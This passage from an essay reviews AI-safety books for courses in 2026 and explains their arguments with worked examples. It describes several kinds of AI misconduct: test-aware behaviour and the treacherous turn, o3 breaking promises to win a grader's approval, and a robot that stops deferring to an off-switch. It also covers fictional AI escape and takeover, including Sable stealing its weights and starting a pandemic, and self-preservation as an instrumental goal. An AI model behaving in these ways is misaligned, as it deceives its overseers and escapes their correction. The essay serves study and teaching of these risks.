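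Anthropic has looked for the same thing in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, readings of this activity linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. The paper criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

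These results support Bostrom's claim that a clean record can mislead, but they fall well short of supporting the rest of his argument. In a treacherous turn, a machine hides its goal for months or years until it is strong enough to win. A model can take fewer shortcuts when someone mentions a benchmark without any plan that lasts beyond its current task. Students should be able to explain that difference, and *Superintelligence* gives them the concept but not the evidence.

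### Life 3.0

Life 3.0 is easier to read than Superintelligence and much less of a single argument. Tegmark describes three stages of life, the last of which can redesign its own body. He points out that the connections in a human brain store far more information than human DNA, and jokes that pacemakers and artificial teeth may have brought us to Life 2.1.

The scheme is simple enough for a first class but still provokes debate. A language model can't build itself a new computer, but if AI does much of the research that leads to the next model, as METR's findings suggest, it is helping to design its own successor. Students can argue about whether that counts as Life 3.0, or as life at all, without knowing any mathematics.

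Life 3.0 opens with a story about the Omega Team, a group inside a large technology company that secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. Prometheus is especially good at designing AI systems and soon produces much better versions of itself. The team keeps it off the internet for fear that it will escape. They first make money by having it do small paid jobs online, then by having it make animated films, and later by selling new technologies through a web of companies. With the profits they buy news organisations, win the public's trust, weaken governments and end up running the world. In Chapter 4 Tegmark returns to the story and considers how Prometheus might have escaped.

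The Omegas' main precaution, keeping their AI off the internet, now looks quaint because hardly anybody takes it. Companies routinely connect their agents to the internet and sell access to them. The Omegas' secrecy has aged better. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones the public can use, and METR needed special access to find out how fast Anthropic was moving. A class could mark which steps in the story would be easier today and which would be harder.

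Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. The definition has aged well because it doesn't mention how a system works or whether it is conscious. It also allows for many kinds of intelligence, since goals differ, and Tegmark warns against measuring them all with one number like IQ. This makes it useful to read alongside Bostrom's growth relation, which needs such a number. Students who accept the definition have already accepted part of the orthogonality thesis, because a system can be good at reaching a terrible goal.

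The middle of Life 3.0 sets out a dozen possible futures. In one, humans and superintelligent machines live side by side under a system of property rights. In another, a kindly AI runs everything and enforces strict rules. An "enslaved god" does whatever its human owners want, while a "protector god" helps people so discreetly that many doubt it exists. Machines may also replace humanity, by force or as heirs people are proud of, or keep a few humans like zoo animals. In other futures nobody builds superintelligence, because a surveillance state forbids it, because people go back to simpler technology, or because they destroy themselves first. Tegmark compares the futures on questions such as whether humans survive, are in control and are happy, and asks readers which they would choose.

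Life 3.0 suits open discussion because a student can defend preferring its "protector god" scenario to its "benevolent dictator" without having taken a computing class. The disagreements are mostly about freedom, work and what makes a life go well, and these questions were no easier to answer in 2026 than in 2017.

The chapter on the near future in *Life 3.0* has aged worst. Tegmark advises young people to choose careers that need social skills, creativity or work in unpredictable surroundings, and he lists programmers and artists, along with nurses and hairdressers, among the relatively safe choices. Students in 2026 have watched AI take over much of the work of writing software. The most recent AI successes he describes are systems that play Go and video games. The chapter is still a decent historical document, and I expect a class would enjoy checking its predictions.

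### What to assign with each book

Most of the value of *Superintelligence* is in Chapters 4, 5, 7 and 8. Students assigned these chapters should first read a current account of how developers train models, so that they don't picture a hand-written program editing itself. They should also read a critic on the speed of takeoff, either Thorstad or some of the short objections from 2014 and 2015, followed by METR's assessment or whatever has replaced it. They should read recent evidence on models that recognise when they are being tested alongside Bostrom's discussion of the treacherous turn.

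*Life 3.0* needs fewer technical corrections than *Superintelligence*, but its argument has a larger gap. Tegmark describes a dozen futures but gives readers little help in judging which are likely, so a class can spend an hour just discussing which ones they prefer. Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*, or the shorter paper "The Superintelligent Will" that the Queens College instructor used, would supply some of the missing reasoning. Students could then ask which of Bostrom's premises would have to be true or false for each future to happen. For example, the property-rights future seems to require that nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage, and the enslaved god requires that its owners can tell real obedience from temporary obedience. The chapter on jobs needs to be replaced with a reading from the current year.

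## How well Human Compatible and The Alignment Problem have aged

Russell's *Human Compatible* proposes a different way of building AI, which developers have mostly not adopted. Christian's *The Alignment Problem* reports on what researchers were already trying, including, late in the book, a method that soon became a standard step in making chatbots. Both books explain the basic difficulty well, but neither covers the systems students now use, so an instructor has to say which chapters describe current practice and which describe the field's history.

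### Russell's objection to fixed objectives

Russell wants to replace the standard model of AI, a machine with a fixed objective. This model comes from the field's usual definition of intelligence, which says that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he notes that other fields work the same way: control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an error, and economists maximise welfare or profit.

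The approach worked while machines were weak, because someone who had set the wrong objective could usually switch the machine off and try again. Russell argues that it fails as machines become more capable. People can't list everything they care about, and a capable machine may reach the stated objective in ways that harm whatever they left out. It might even deceive people for a while, without malice, because deception is part of the best plan. Russell therefore changes one word of the definition, so that machines should achieve *our* objectives, which they can never observe directly.

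In Russell's social media example, software gets more clicks by making people more predictable. In *Human Compatible*, he blames such software for the resurgence of fascism, among other things, but in his later essay he says only that it may be contributing to polarisation and extremism. Students should probably read the essay, which is more careful, free, and only a few pages long.

A remark in Chapter 7 of Human Compatible has aged awkwardly. Russell says people would have roughly no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived as a black box, so they should design safe machines from the start. He dismisses methods that guarantee nobody will understand the result, such as copying a brain or simulating evolution, as obviously a bad idea. Deep learning comes close to guaranteeing this, and companies now use it to make their most capable systems. Safety researchers therefore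 face something close to the task Russell set aside, which was controlling a black box.

### Three principles and a paperclip game

Russell offers three principles to guide researchers in designing machines, not as laws for robots to obey. The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behavior.

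Readers often ask whose values Russell wants to install in machines. He replies that he doesn't want to install any, and imagines machines learning a separate model of each person's preferences. The machines would learn from people's behavior without copying it. If a machine watched an official take bribes to pay for his children's education, it should learn that he badly wants his children to succeed, and look for ways to help that don't hurt anyone else.

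The second principle is the unusual one. In the 1980s AI researchers accepted that a machine must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they still treated the objective as known. In the essay, Russell gives a technical reason why this can look harmless. A machine that can never learn more about its objective can replace all the possible objectives with their average and behave in exactly the same way. The uncertainty changes its behaviour only if it can get more evidence about the objective while it is working.

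An assistance game is Russell's mathematical version of the three principles. In it, a machine that doesn't know a person's preferences has to help satisfy them. In his first example, Harriet, a human, values a paperclip and a staple at amounts that add up to $1. Robbie, a robot, knows only that a paperclip is worth between $0 and $1 to her. Harriet goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

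Suppose a paperclip is worth 45¢ to Harriet and a staple 55¢. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would infer from this that she strongly prefers staples and would make 90 of them, worth $49.50. If she instead makes one of each, worth $1, he makes 50 of each, worth $50. Harriet loses 10¢ on her own move but gains 50¢ on his.

In the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player has a reason to change), Harriet makes one paperclip and one staple whenever a paperclip is worth between about 44.6¢ and 55.4¢ to her. Students can check the lower limit. If v is the value of a paperclip in dollars, choosing staples yields 92 staples worth $92(1 − v), and choosing one of each yields 51 pairs worth $51. These values are equal when v is about 0.446.

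"One of each" comes to mean "I value them about equally", even though nobody gave Harriet and Robbie a code. Human teachers similarly slow down and explain a step that they would normally do without thinking. A machine that assumed Harriet was acting as if she were alone would misread her.

### The hotel booking

Russell's off-switch example uses the same two characters. Robbie is considering booking Harriet into an expensive hotel. He thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, so booking at once is worth +10 on average. Switching himself off is worth 0. He can also explain his plan and wait for Harriet to either let him go ahead or switch him off.

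From Robbie's point of view, there is a 60% chance that Harriet will like the plan, with an average value of +30 if she does. There is a 40% chance that she will dislike it and switch him off, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. Robbie does better by leaving the switch alone, even though obedience is not one of his goals.

Russell co-wrote the paper from the Stanford course, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which had proved the general result. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof holds only if the person's decision depends on what she wants. If the switch worked at random, Robbie would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to protect it.

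Russell discusses human error only in words, but the arithmetic is a short exercise, like the one suggested by the Stanford game. If Harriet makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, whether the plan is good or bad, the good plans contribute 0.6 × 30 × (1 − e). The bad plans she lets through contribute 0.4 × (−20) × e, because the average value of a bad plan is −20. The total is 18 − 26e, which falls below +10 once e passes 8/26, or about 31%. Above that error rate, Robbie does better by booking without asking.

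The error rate of 31% depends on how unsure Robbie was to begin with, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a more confident robot that puts the booking's value between −10 and +90. The first two rows below are Russell's and Neth's cases, and the third extends the pattern to an even more confident robot.

| Robbie's belief about the value | Book at once | Wait | Robbie stops waiting when errors pass |
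|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | 1.2% |
| −1 to +99 | 49 | 49.005 − 49.01e | 0.01% |

The limit on human error is the expected harm from bad plans divided by the sum of expected harm and expected benefit. In Russell's example, that is 8 ÷ (8 + 18), or about 31%. As the machine becomes more certain that its plan is good, it gains less from asking, so a lower rate of human error is enough to make asking worse than acting without asking.

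Assuming a constant error rate underrates Harriet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the chance that she lets an action of value U go ahead is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, she lets through an action worth −2 about 45% of the time, but one worth −20 only about 12% of the time. In the hotel example, her overall error rate is then about 14%, and waiting is worth about 16.5. If she erred at that same rate on every action, waiting would be worth about 14.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

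### How far the off-switch result reaches

Making the machine as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine more uncertain than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that Harriet's decision is Robbie's only source of information in their game. If he had another source, he might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for himself. A language model trained on a large part of what people have written has many other sources.

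The first of Neth's two broader doubts is that a machine might not value learning at all. The theorem assumes a machine that maximises average value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives special weight to the worst case can rationally avoid information, because information is sometimes misleading. Perfect updating is also too hard to compute in general, and an advanced machine would probably know that its own updating could go wrong.

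The second doubt is about mistaken signals, as in the table. Neth notes that Robbie might listen to Harriet and then book the hotel anyway. At an error rate of 2%, the confident robot would book the hotel no matter what she said. Even after a refusal, booking would be worth about +2.8, because the refusal would have about a 16% chance of being a mistake, and a good booking gains 45 on average while a bad one loses only 5. An outsider might think this reasonable if the robot's starting beliefs were sensible. But Russell proposed uncertainty because people can't write down the right objective, and the right starting beliefs about human preferences may be just as hard to write down.

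Russell anticipates part of this. He agrees that an autonomous car should not let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the freeway. He also warns that Robbie can become certain of something false. If Robbie assumes from the start that a paperclip is worth between 25¢ and 75¢ to Harriet, and the truth is 12¢, he will eventually become sure it is 25¢ and stop asking. Robbie can avoid this by never ruling out a possible preference, but Russell admits he knows of no working machine that can do this for an open-ended list of things people might care about.

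Russell says he is confident that his core idea will survive such complications. Neth accepts the broad aim of teaching machines as they go along but objects to the word "provably" in Russell's phrase "provably beneficial AI". The problem remains open, but a class can work through the whole dispute with no math harder than averages, which makes Chapter 8 unusually good teaching material.

### Christian's three parts

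*The Alignment Problem* has nine chapters in three parts. The first part, "Prophecy", covers systems that make predictions, including biased data, fairness and the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its answers. The second, "Agency", covers systems that learn to act through reward. The third, "Normativity", covers teaching machines what people want by having them imitate people, having them infer it from behaviour, and making them appropriately unsure.

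Christian usually introduces an idea through a researcher who ran into a problem. The chapter on transparency describes Rich Caruana's work in the 1990s on predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Caruana's neural network was the most accurate model, but a simpler one trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthmatic patients did survive more often, because hospitals gave them intensive care at once. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home could have killed them. Caruana advised against using the network, since it had probably learned the same rule and nobody could inspect it to see what else it had learned.

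Christian's website quotes Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, praising *The Alignment Problem* for introducing the main characters in research on fairness, along with its roots and limitations. This way of reporting helps the book age slowly, because an accurate account of what Caruana found in the 1990s remains accurate. The book's proportions have dated, because it gives language models only a small share of its space, and an author starting a book about machine learning today would have to give them most of it.

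Christian and Russell are also less independent of each other than a reading list might suggest. Russell recommends *The Alignment Problem* on its cover, and the British edition of *Human Compatible* has a recommendation from Christian, who writes that no researcher has "shown more clearly a pathway forward". Russell's work also appears in the last part of *The Alignment Problem*. A teacher who assigns both books therefore gets two accounts of Russell's ideas and needs another source for serious criticism of them. Neth's paper would be a good choice.

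### Why a risk score can't satisfy everyone

The fairness chapter of *The Alignment Problem* focuses on a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black people as high-risk about twice as often as white people. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers soon showed that both sides could be right, and that no adjustment to the program would have satisfied both.

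An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two groups have 1,000 defendants each. In Group A 500 will reoffend, and in Group B 300 will. In both groups, the program misses 35% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the program flags | 325 | 195 |
| Everyone the program flags | 542 | 325 |
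| People flagged who won't reoffend | 217 | 130 |
| People who won't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

The second row is 65% of the first, and the third is the second divided by 0.6. The remaining rows follow by subtraction and division. Harmless people are more than twice as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. Nobody programmed this difference, which comes from the base rates.

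With better data, an engineer could bring Group A's false positive rate down to 19% while still flagging the same 325 reoffenders. But then about 78% of the people flagged in Group A would reoffend, against 60% in Group B, so the same label would mean different things. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The base rates are also open to question, because courts record arrests, not crimes. If the police watch one group more closely, its rate will look higher than it is.

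This is arithmetic, so advances in AI cannot make it outdated. The same problem arises whether a simple formula or a large language model produces the score. The chapter is probably the best in either book for students who doubt that superintelligence is worth a week of their time.

### Learning from comparisons

In Chapter 8, Christian describes a method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. Writing a formula that rewards a good backflip is hard, but most people can recognise one. So they showed a person two short clips of the robot moving and asked which looked more like a backflip.

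A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score, and the difference between the scores sets the predicted chance that the person will prefer the first:

P(first preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(b − a))

Here a and b are the scores of the first and second clips. If a is 2 and b is 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is about 73%. If the person picks the second clip, training lowers a and raises b. Meanwhile, the robot practises movements that the reward model scores highly, and the person compares some of the new clips. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot could do a backflip that nobody had managed to specify.

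The researchers also saw how the method can fail. In another task, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. The person comparing its attempts judged them by appearance, so the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it only seemed to be grasping the object.

OpenAI and others then replaced the clips with text. People compared two answers to the same question, a reward model learned their preferences, and a language model learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It was an important step in making ChatGPT, which was released two years after Christian's book. Some form of preference training has since become standard for large language models. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes the reward model as the cornerstone of the method and a stand-in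 for human values.

Christian could not have known how widely developers would use the method that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A student who understands his account already knows the main idea behind a chatbot's training, but needs a lecture or a recent article to explain what changed when developers moved from robots to text.

### How much of Russell's proposal is in use

Current systems follow Russell's third principle in part. Preference training uses people's choices as evidence of what they want, and language models are first trained on an even larger record of human behaviour. In *Human Compatible*, Russell cited this kind of record as a reason for optimism, since books, films and broadcasts are full of people doing things and other people being upset about it. That was a good forecast of where the data would come from.

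The second principle is mostly missing. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, which averages away the uncertainty that Russell wanted to keep. *AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that RLHF doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals. When people rate one answer at a time, a complete answer tends to beat a clarifying question, even when the question would have led to a better result. Chatbots sometimes ask what a user means and adjust as a conversation goes on, so they get some information about preferences while they work, but nothing like the off-switch theorem applies to them.

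Some researchers do build reward models that express uncertainty. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* distinguishes uncertainty that comes from people disagreeing or being unclear from uncertainty that comes from the reward model having seen too little data. A trainer can use either kind to score answers cautiously. If two answers score 8 and 7, but the first score could be off by 3 and the second by only half a point, subtracting the uncertainty gives 5 and 6.5, so the second answer ranks higher. This makes it harder for a model in training to exploit the reward model's mistakes, but the finished chatbot still has no particular reason to wait for permission.

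Full assistance games remain a research subject. *AssistanceZero* shows that deep reinforcement learning can solve fairly complex ones. In its Minecraft building game, the assistant has to work out what a person is trying to build and help with it. The researchers needed a realistic model of how people respond to the assistant's actions. The paper proposes replacing RLHF with something similar for language models. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists the subject as one research agenda among others, with Russell among the people working on it. There is no public sign that a leading developer trains its main models with assistance games.

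Russell thinks language models break with his approach. In *Human Compatible*, he says a robot that watches him every morning should learn that he wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. He calls this easy to fix, because designers can attach the preference to the person. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he argues that training a model to imitate people does the opposite, and he calls it a fundamental mistake. People pursue goals, so a good imitator is likely to acquire human goals and pursue them on its own account. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade someone to marry it.

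That may be too strong, since a system can write convincingly in the voice of someone who wants coffee without wanting anything. But the talk is an important update to the book, because in 2019 Russell was mainly worried about objectives that people write down, and imitation can produce goals that nobody specified.

### Training a model to please its grader

Christian's introduction describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The program had no concept of anyone scoring it. A large language model can learn from its training data how developers grade models, so it could pick up a more general habit of working out what the grader wants and supplying it.

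Researchers at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research looked for this habit in OpenAI's o3 (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). The habit is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intent, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore changed what o3 believed about the grader.

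Researchers took versions of o3 from early and late in a long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy of each on documents that said the reverse. They used training rather than instructions because the model might have disbelieved the instructions or realised it was being tested. Each copy then did a task in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the job.

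| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the 9% is the more revealing figure. The model usually kept its word once it believed that the grader wanted honesty. In 14 coding tests on harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

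Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On average, changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 points for the ordinary version.

These were unfinished versions of one model, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The documents may also have had side effects, since both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than before, perhaps because honesty came up so often in all the documents. The experiment doesn't show how the o3 that the public used would have behaved, but it is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen this habit.

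Readers of Christian will recognise the simulated hand, except that this system knows how it is being observed. It also shows how much Russell's approach depends on his first principle. Robbie gains nothing by tricking Harriet into approving, because he treats her approval as evidence about what she wants, but a model that seeks the approval itself might gain a lot. *AssistanceZero* makes the same point in favour of assistance games, in which an assistant does well only by serving the person's real goal.

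Russell's three principles describe what a safe machine would try to do, but he doesn't explain how to train a neural network to have that aim. In a Minecraft game, researchers can know what the player is supposed to build and score the assistant on that goal. Outside a game, they have only what people say and do, which a model can learn to manipulate. Højmark and colleagues add that punishing the bad behaviour may not help, since a model whose goal is its grader's approval could learn what the grader now rewards and keep the same goal.

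### Which chapters still describe the field

The preface and chapter titles make both books easy to divide. The judgements below are for a class that has had a recent introduction to language models.

| Chapters | Subject | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible* 1–3 | What intelligence is and how AI might progress | Chapter 2 for its account of rational choice; much of the rest as history |
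| *Human Compatible* 4–6 | Misuse, loss of control, and replies to sceptics | Arguments still current; examples need updating |
| *Human Compatible* 7–8 | The three principles and assistance games | A live research proposal, not current practice |
| *Human Compatible* 9–10 | Conflicting and changing preferences; what to do next | Chapter 9 still current; Chapter 10 needs recent readings on policy |
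| *The Alignment Problem* 1–3 | Biased data, fairness and transparency | Fairness still current; the technical parts of the other two as history |
| *The Alignment Problem* 4–6 | Learning from reward | History, but useful again |
| *The Alignment Problem* 7–9 | Imitation, inference and uncertainty | The best background to how developers train language models |

In Chapter 3 of *Human Compatible*, Russell lists understanding language among the breakthroughs still to come. In 2026, this mostly shows students how quickly the field moved. His appendix on machine learning won't prepare them for current systems. Chapter 2 is worth keeping because it introduces expected utility, which students need to understand the hotel example. Russell explains the concept with a choice between a certain $10 million and a 1% chance of slightly more than $1 billion. The average winnings are almost the same, yet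 nearly everyone would take the certain $10 million.

In Chapter 7, Russell gives some reasons for optimism. He expected companies to build machines that defer to people because customers would not buy a household robot that cooked the cat. He was partly right, since customers do want models that follow instructions, but they also pay for agents that finish long jobs without stopping to ask. He added that, to his knowledge, all the major players were publishing their safety research openly. Companies still publish a great deal of it, but Anthropic withheld most of METR's key evidence on how fast its models were improving. The 2023 afterword in the British edition was written too early to cover any of this.

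The chapters on animal training and reward in the middle of *The Alignment Problem* have become more relevant since publication. They could seem like a detour when chatbots learned mainly from text and human ratings, but developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train agents. Christian's stories about rewards that went wrong prepare students well for Højmark and colleagues. The book's coverage of transparency has aged less well. Caruana's question is as important as ever, but researchers have since developed many new tools for looking inside language models, and a student who stopped at 2020 would miss nearly all of them.

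A general audience can follow Christian's stories without a lecturer, which may be why the book still worked for Bowdoin's community read five years after it appeared. Students need more help with Russell's proposal. An instructor who makes *Human Compatible* optional, as the Michigan list does, could still require the few pages on the hotel booking and spend half an hour on what happens when Harriet makes mistakes. Students who have worked out the 31% error rate themselves can then read Neth to see why a more confident machine would tolerate far fewer mistakes.

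## Whether a book written to persuade can serve as a course text

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to persuade the public, and through it governments, to stop the development of superintelligence. This makes it the hardest of the five books to defend as a course text. Russell also writes to persuade, but he argues for a new way of building AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban and say that everyone will die without one.

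They argue that companies grow AI systems rather than design them, so the systems end up with goals nobody chose. Almost any such goals would lead a superintelligence to take resources that people need to live. People would lose the resulting conflict and get no second try, so they conclude that governments must stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that the authors spend little time on dates and say only that someone will predictably build a superintelligence at some point.

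### Goals that nobody chose

Engineers can't tell how an AI will behave by looking at its hundreds of billions of weights. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't tell from its DNA how the child will behave. When they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean only that it acts that way, as the chess program Stockfish does when it defends its pieces and sets traps. They argue that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things in this sense.

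The book uses evolution to explain why an AI might want the wrong things. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy, and people then invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies none. Training could likewise give an AI a drive that produces helpful behaviour in tests but very different behaviour once the AI has more options.

Readers may find the sucralose analogy easier to remember than to interpret. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a social scientist who posts as dvd points out that too much sugar harms health in a rich country, so sucralose arguably moves people there closer to what evolution favoured, and that nobody starves because they can't stop eating it. Kraus adds that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, run tests and change course.

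Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk, doubts that the authors' fears really come from the opacity of training. Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AIs would have alien values, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. Collier also notes that developers train today's models on human writing, and that the models' faults are often easy to understand. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users makes money by keeping them coming back.

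Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that nobody knows how to give an AI the right values by either method. That is a fair answer to the point about 2006, but it doesn't show that the goals will be alien, because an unintended goal can still be a familiar one.

### Survival and open-ended goals

The reviewer dvd accepted that an AI would have strange goals but found no argument that it would want to survive, and suggested it might be as indifferent to its own survival as to ours. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the page about instrumental convergence. They say an AI needs no survival instinct, because if it stops existing, whatever else it wants will probably not happen.

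It is harder to say what would be trying to survive. In the book's fictional takeover, the AI tries to preserve its weights, and the copies running on those weights work together. dvd compares weights to DNA and notes that identical twins don't always cooperate, and that few people would agree to die just because a clone would replace them. The supplement's page on instrumental convergence doesn't settle the question.

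dvd also asks why the AI's appetite would have no limit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in a huge mix of preferences at least one will be open-ended, so a little more matter or energy would always help. dvd objects that goals also get in each other's way. The reviewer would happily kill every mosquito in the back yard, and knows that pesticides would do it, but doesn't spray because that would kill the butterflies and fireflies too.

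Suppose an AI gains √r from using r units of resources, but loses c for each unit because taking it damages something else the AI values. Its net gain, √r − cr, is highest when r = 1/(4c²). The AI therefore stops at 25 units if c is 0.1 and at 2,500 if c is 0.01, and it never stops if c is zero. A competing goal can set a limit, as dvd says, but an AI that cares a tenth as much about the damage takes a hundred times as many resources.

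Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a little concern for people would help at all. In MIRI's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that an AI that liked having humans around might still want to change them, just as even a keen conservationist might edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature. They also list ways of giving people "what they want" that would end badly, such as granting every wish without safeguards until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.

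### Whether people would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The machine could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use science nobody has discovered yet. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. In the story their book tells, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security at the company or the laboratories might have stopped it.

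In a comment under Harms's reply, Collier says the biologists she consulted were all extremely sceptical that an AI could do such bioengineering without many slow experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to rely on simulations, get much more out of existing data, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. A class can't settle this by debate, because the answer depends on how much biology anyone can learn without experiments.

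Kraus also finds the world around Sable too passive. When the story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful AI regulations. Intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers. Kraus thinks job losses, deepfake scams and other visible disruption could alarm people into acting before AI becomes that capable. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this and write in the supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

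### One chance

Yudkowsky and Soares compare building a superintelligence to launching a space probe. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes a Mars probe that flew for 330 days and stopped transmitting three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because a valve had leaked fuel vapour into its lines. Nobody could go and fix it. The argument is that developers can test their ideas on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but the ideas then have to work the first time on an AI that could.

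Collier thinks the claim that humanity gets only one chance depends on a fast takeoff, which the book introduces in two sentences and barely defends. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't require a fast takeoff. Harms adds that the book's story is deliberately one in which Sable can't improve itself much until people have already lost control. In Harms's view, there is only one chance because a failure would be global and irreversible, however slowly AI had improved. Similarly, earlier space missions would help people deflect an asteroid, but they would still have only one chance to do it.

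Collier conceded in the comments that her original wording was too extreme, but she kept her main objection. In the story, engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it devises an escape plan that no earlier system could have carried out. Another commenter suggested that earlier versions had probably had similar thoughts but weren't clever enough to act on them. Collier asked why, in that case, engineers could not have learned from those versions how to contain Sable.

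dvd expects a period in which AIs might be able to kill everyone but could also lose. Strong armies sometimes do lose, and an AI that feared retraining might attack too early. A reader commenting on MIRI's essay *The Problem* estimated that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover look about three times less likely.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a useful definition in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, which ties the critical try to the first moment, if there is one, when AIs could disempower humanity if they tried. People who expect gradual progress can accept that such a moment may come and still hope to be well prepared for it. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much practice on weaker systems will help, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that it not help nearly enough.

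### From danger to a ban

Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, calls the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the basic danger for a general audience. He thinks the last part, on what to do about the danger, is pretty bad and would probably tell readers to skip it. Shlegeris works on AI safety and once worked with both authors.

Shlegeris's main complaint is that the book switches between two claims. It often says that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but at other times it drops the condition. By the time anyone builds superintelligence, people may have used powerful AI for years and become much better at correcting it. He says the book hardly discusses whether this would matter, and he thinks those years would offer many opportunities to reduce the risk.

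Kraus adds that they don't respond to the best plans for using AI to do alignment research. He reports that they do argue that an AI able to find the solutions by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. He finds it hard to rule out an AI that is useful for this work and still safe enough to use.

Students can use arithmetic to see how much certainty the argument needs. If a student gives each of five premises a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the student would have to be about 99% sure of each premise. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. That figure would require being about 99.9% sure of each premise.

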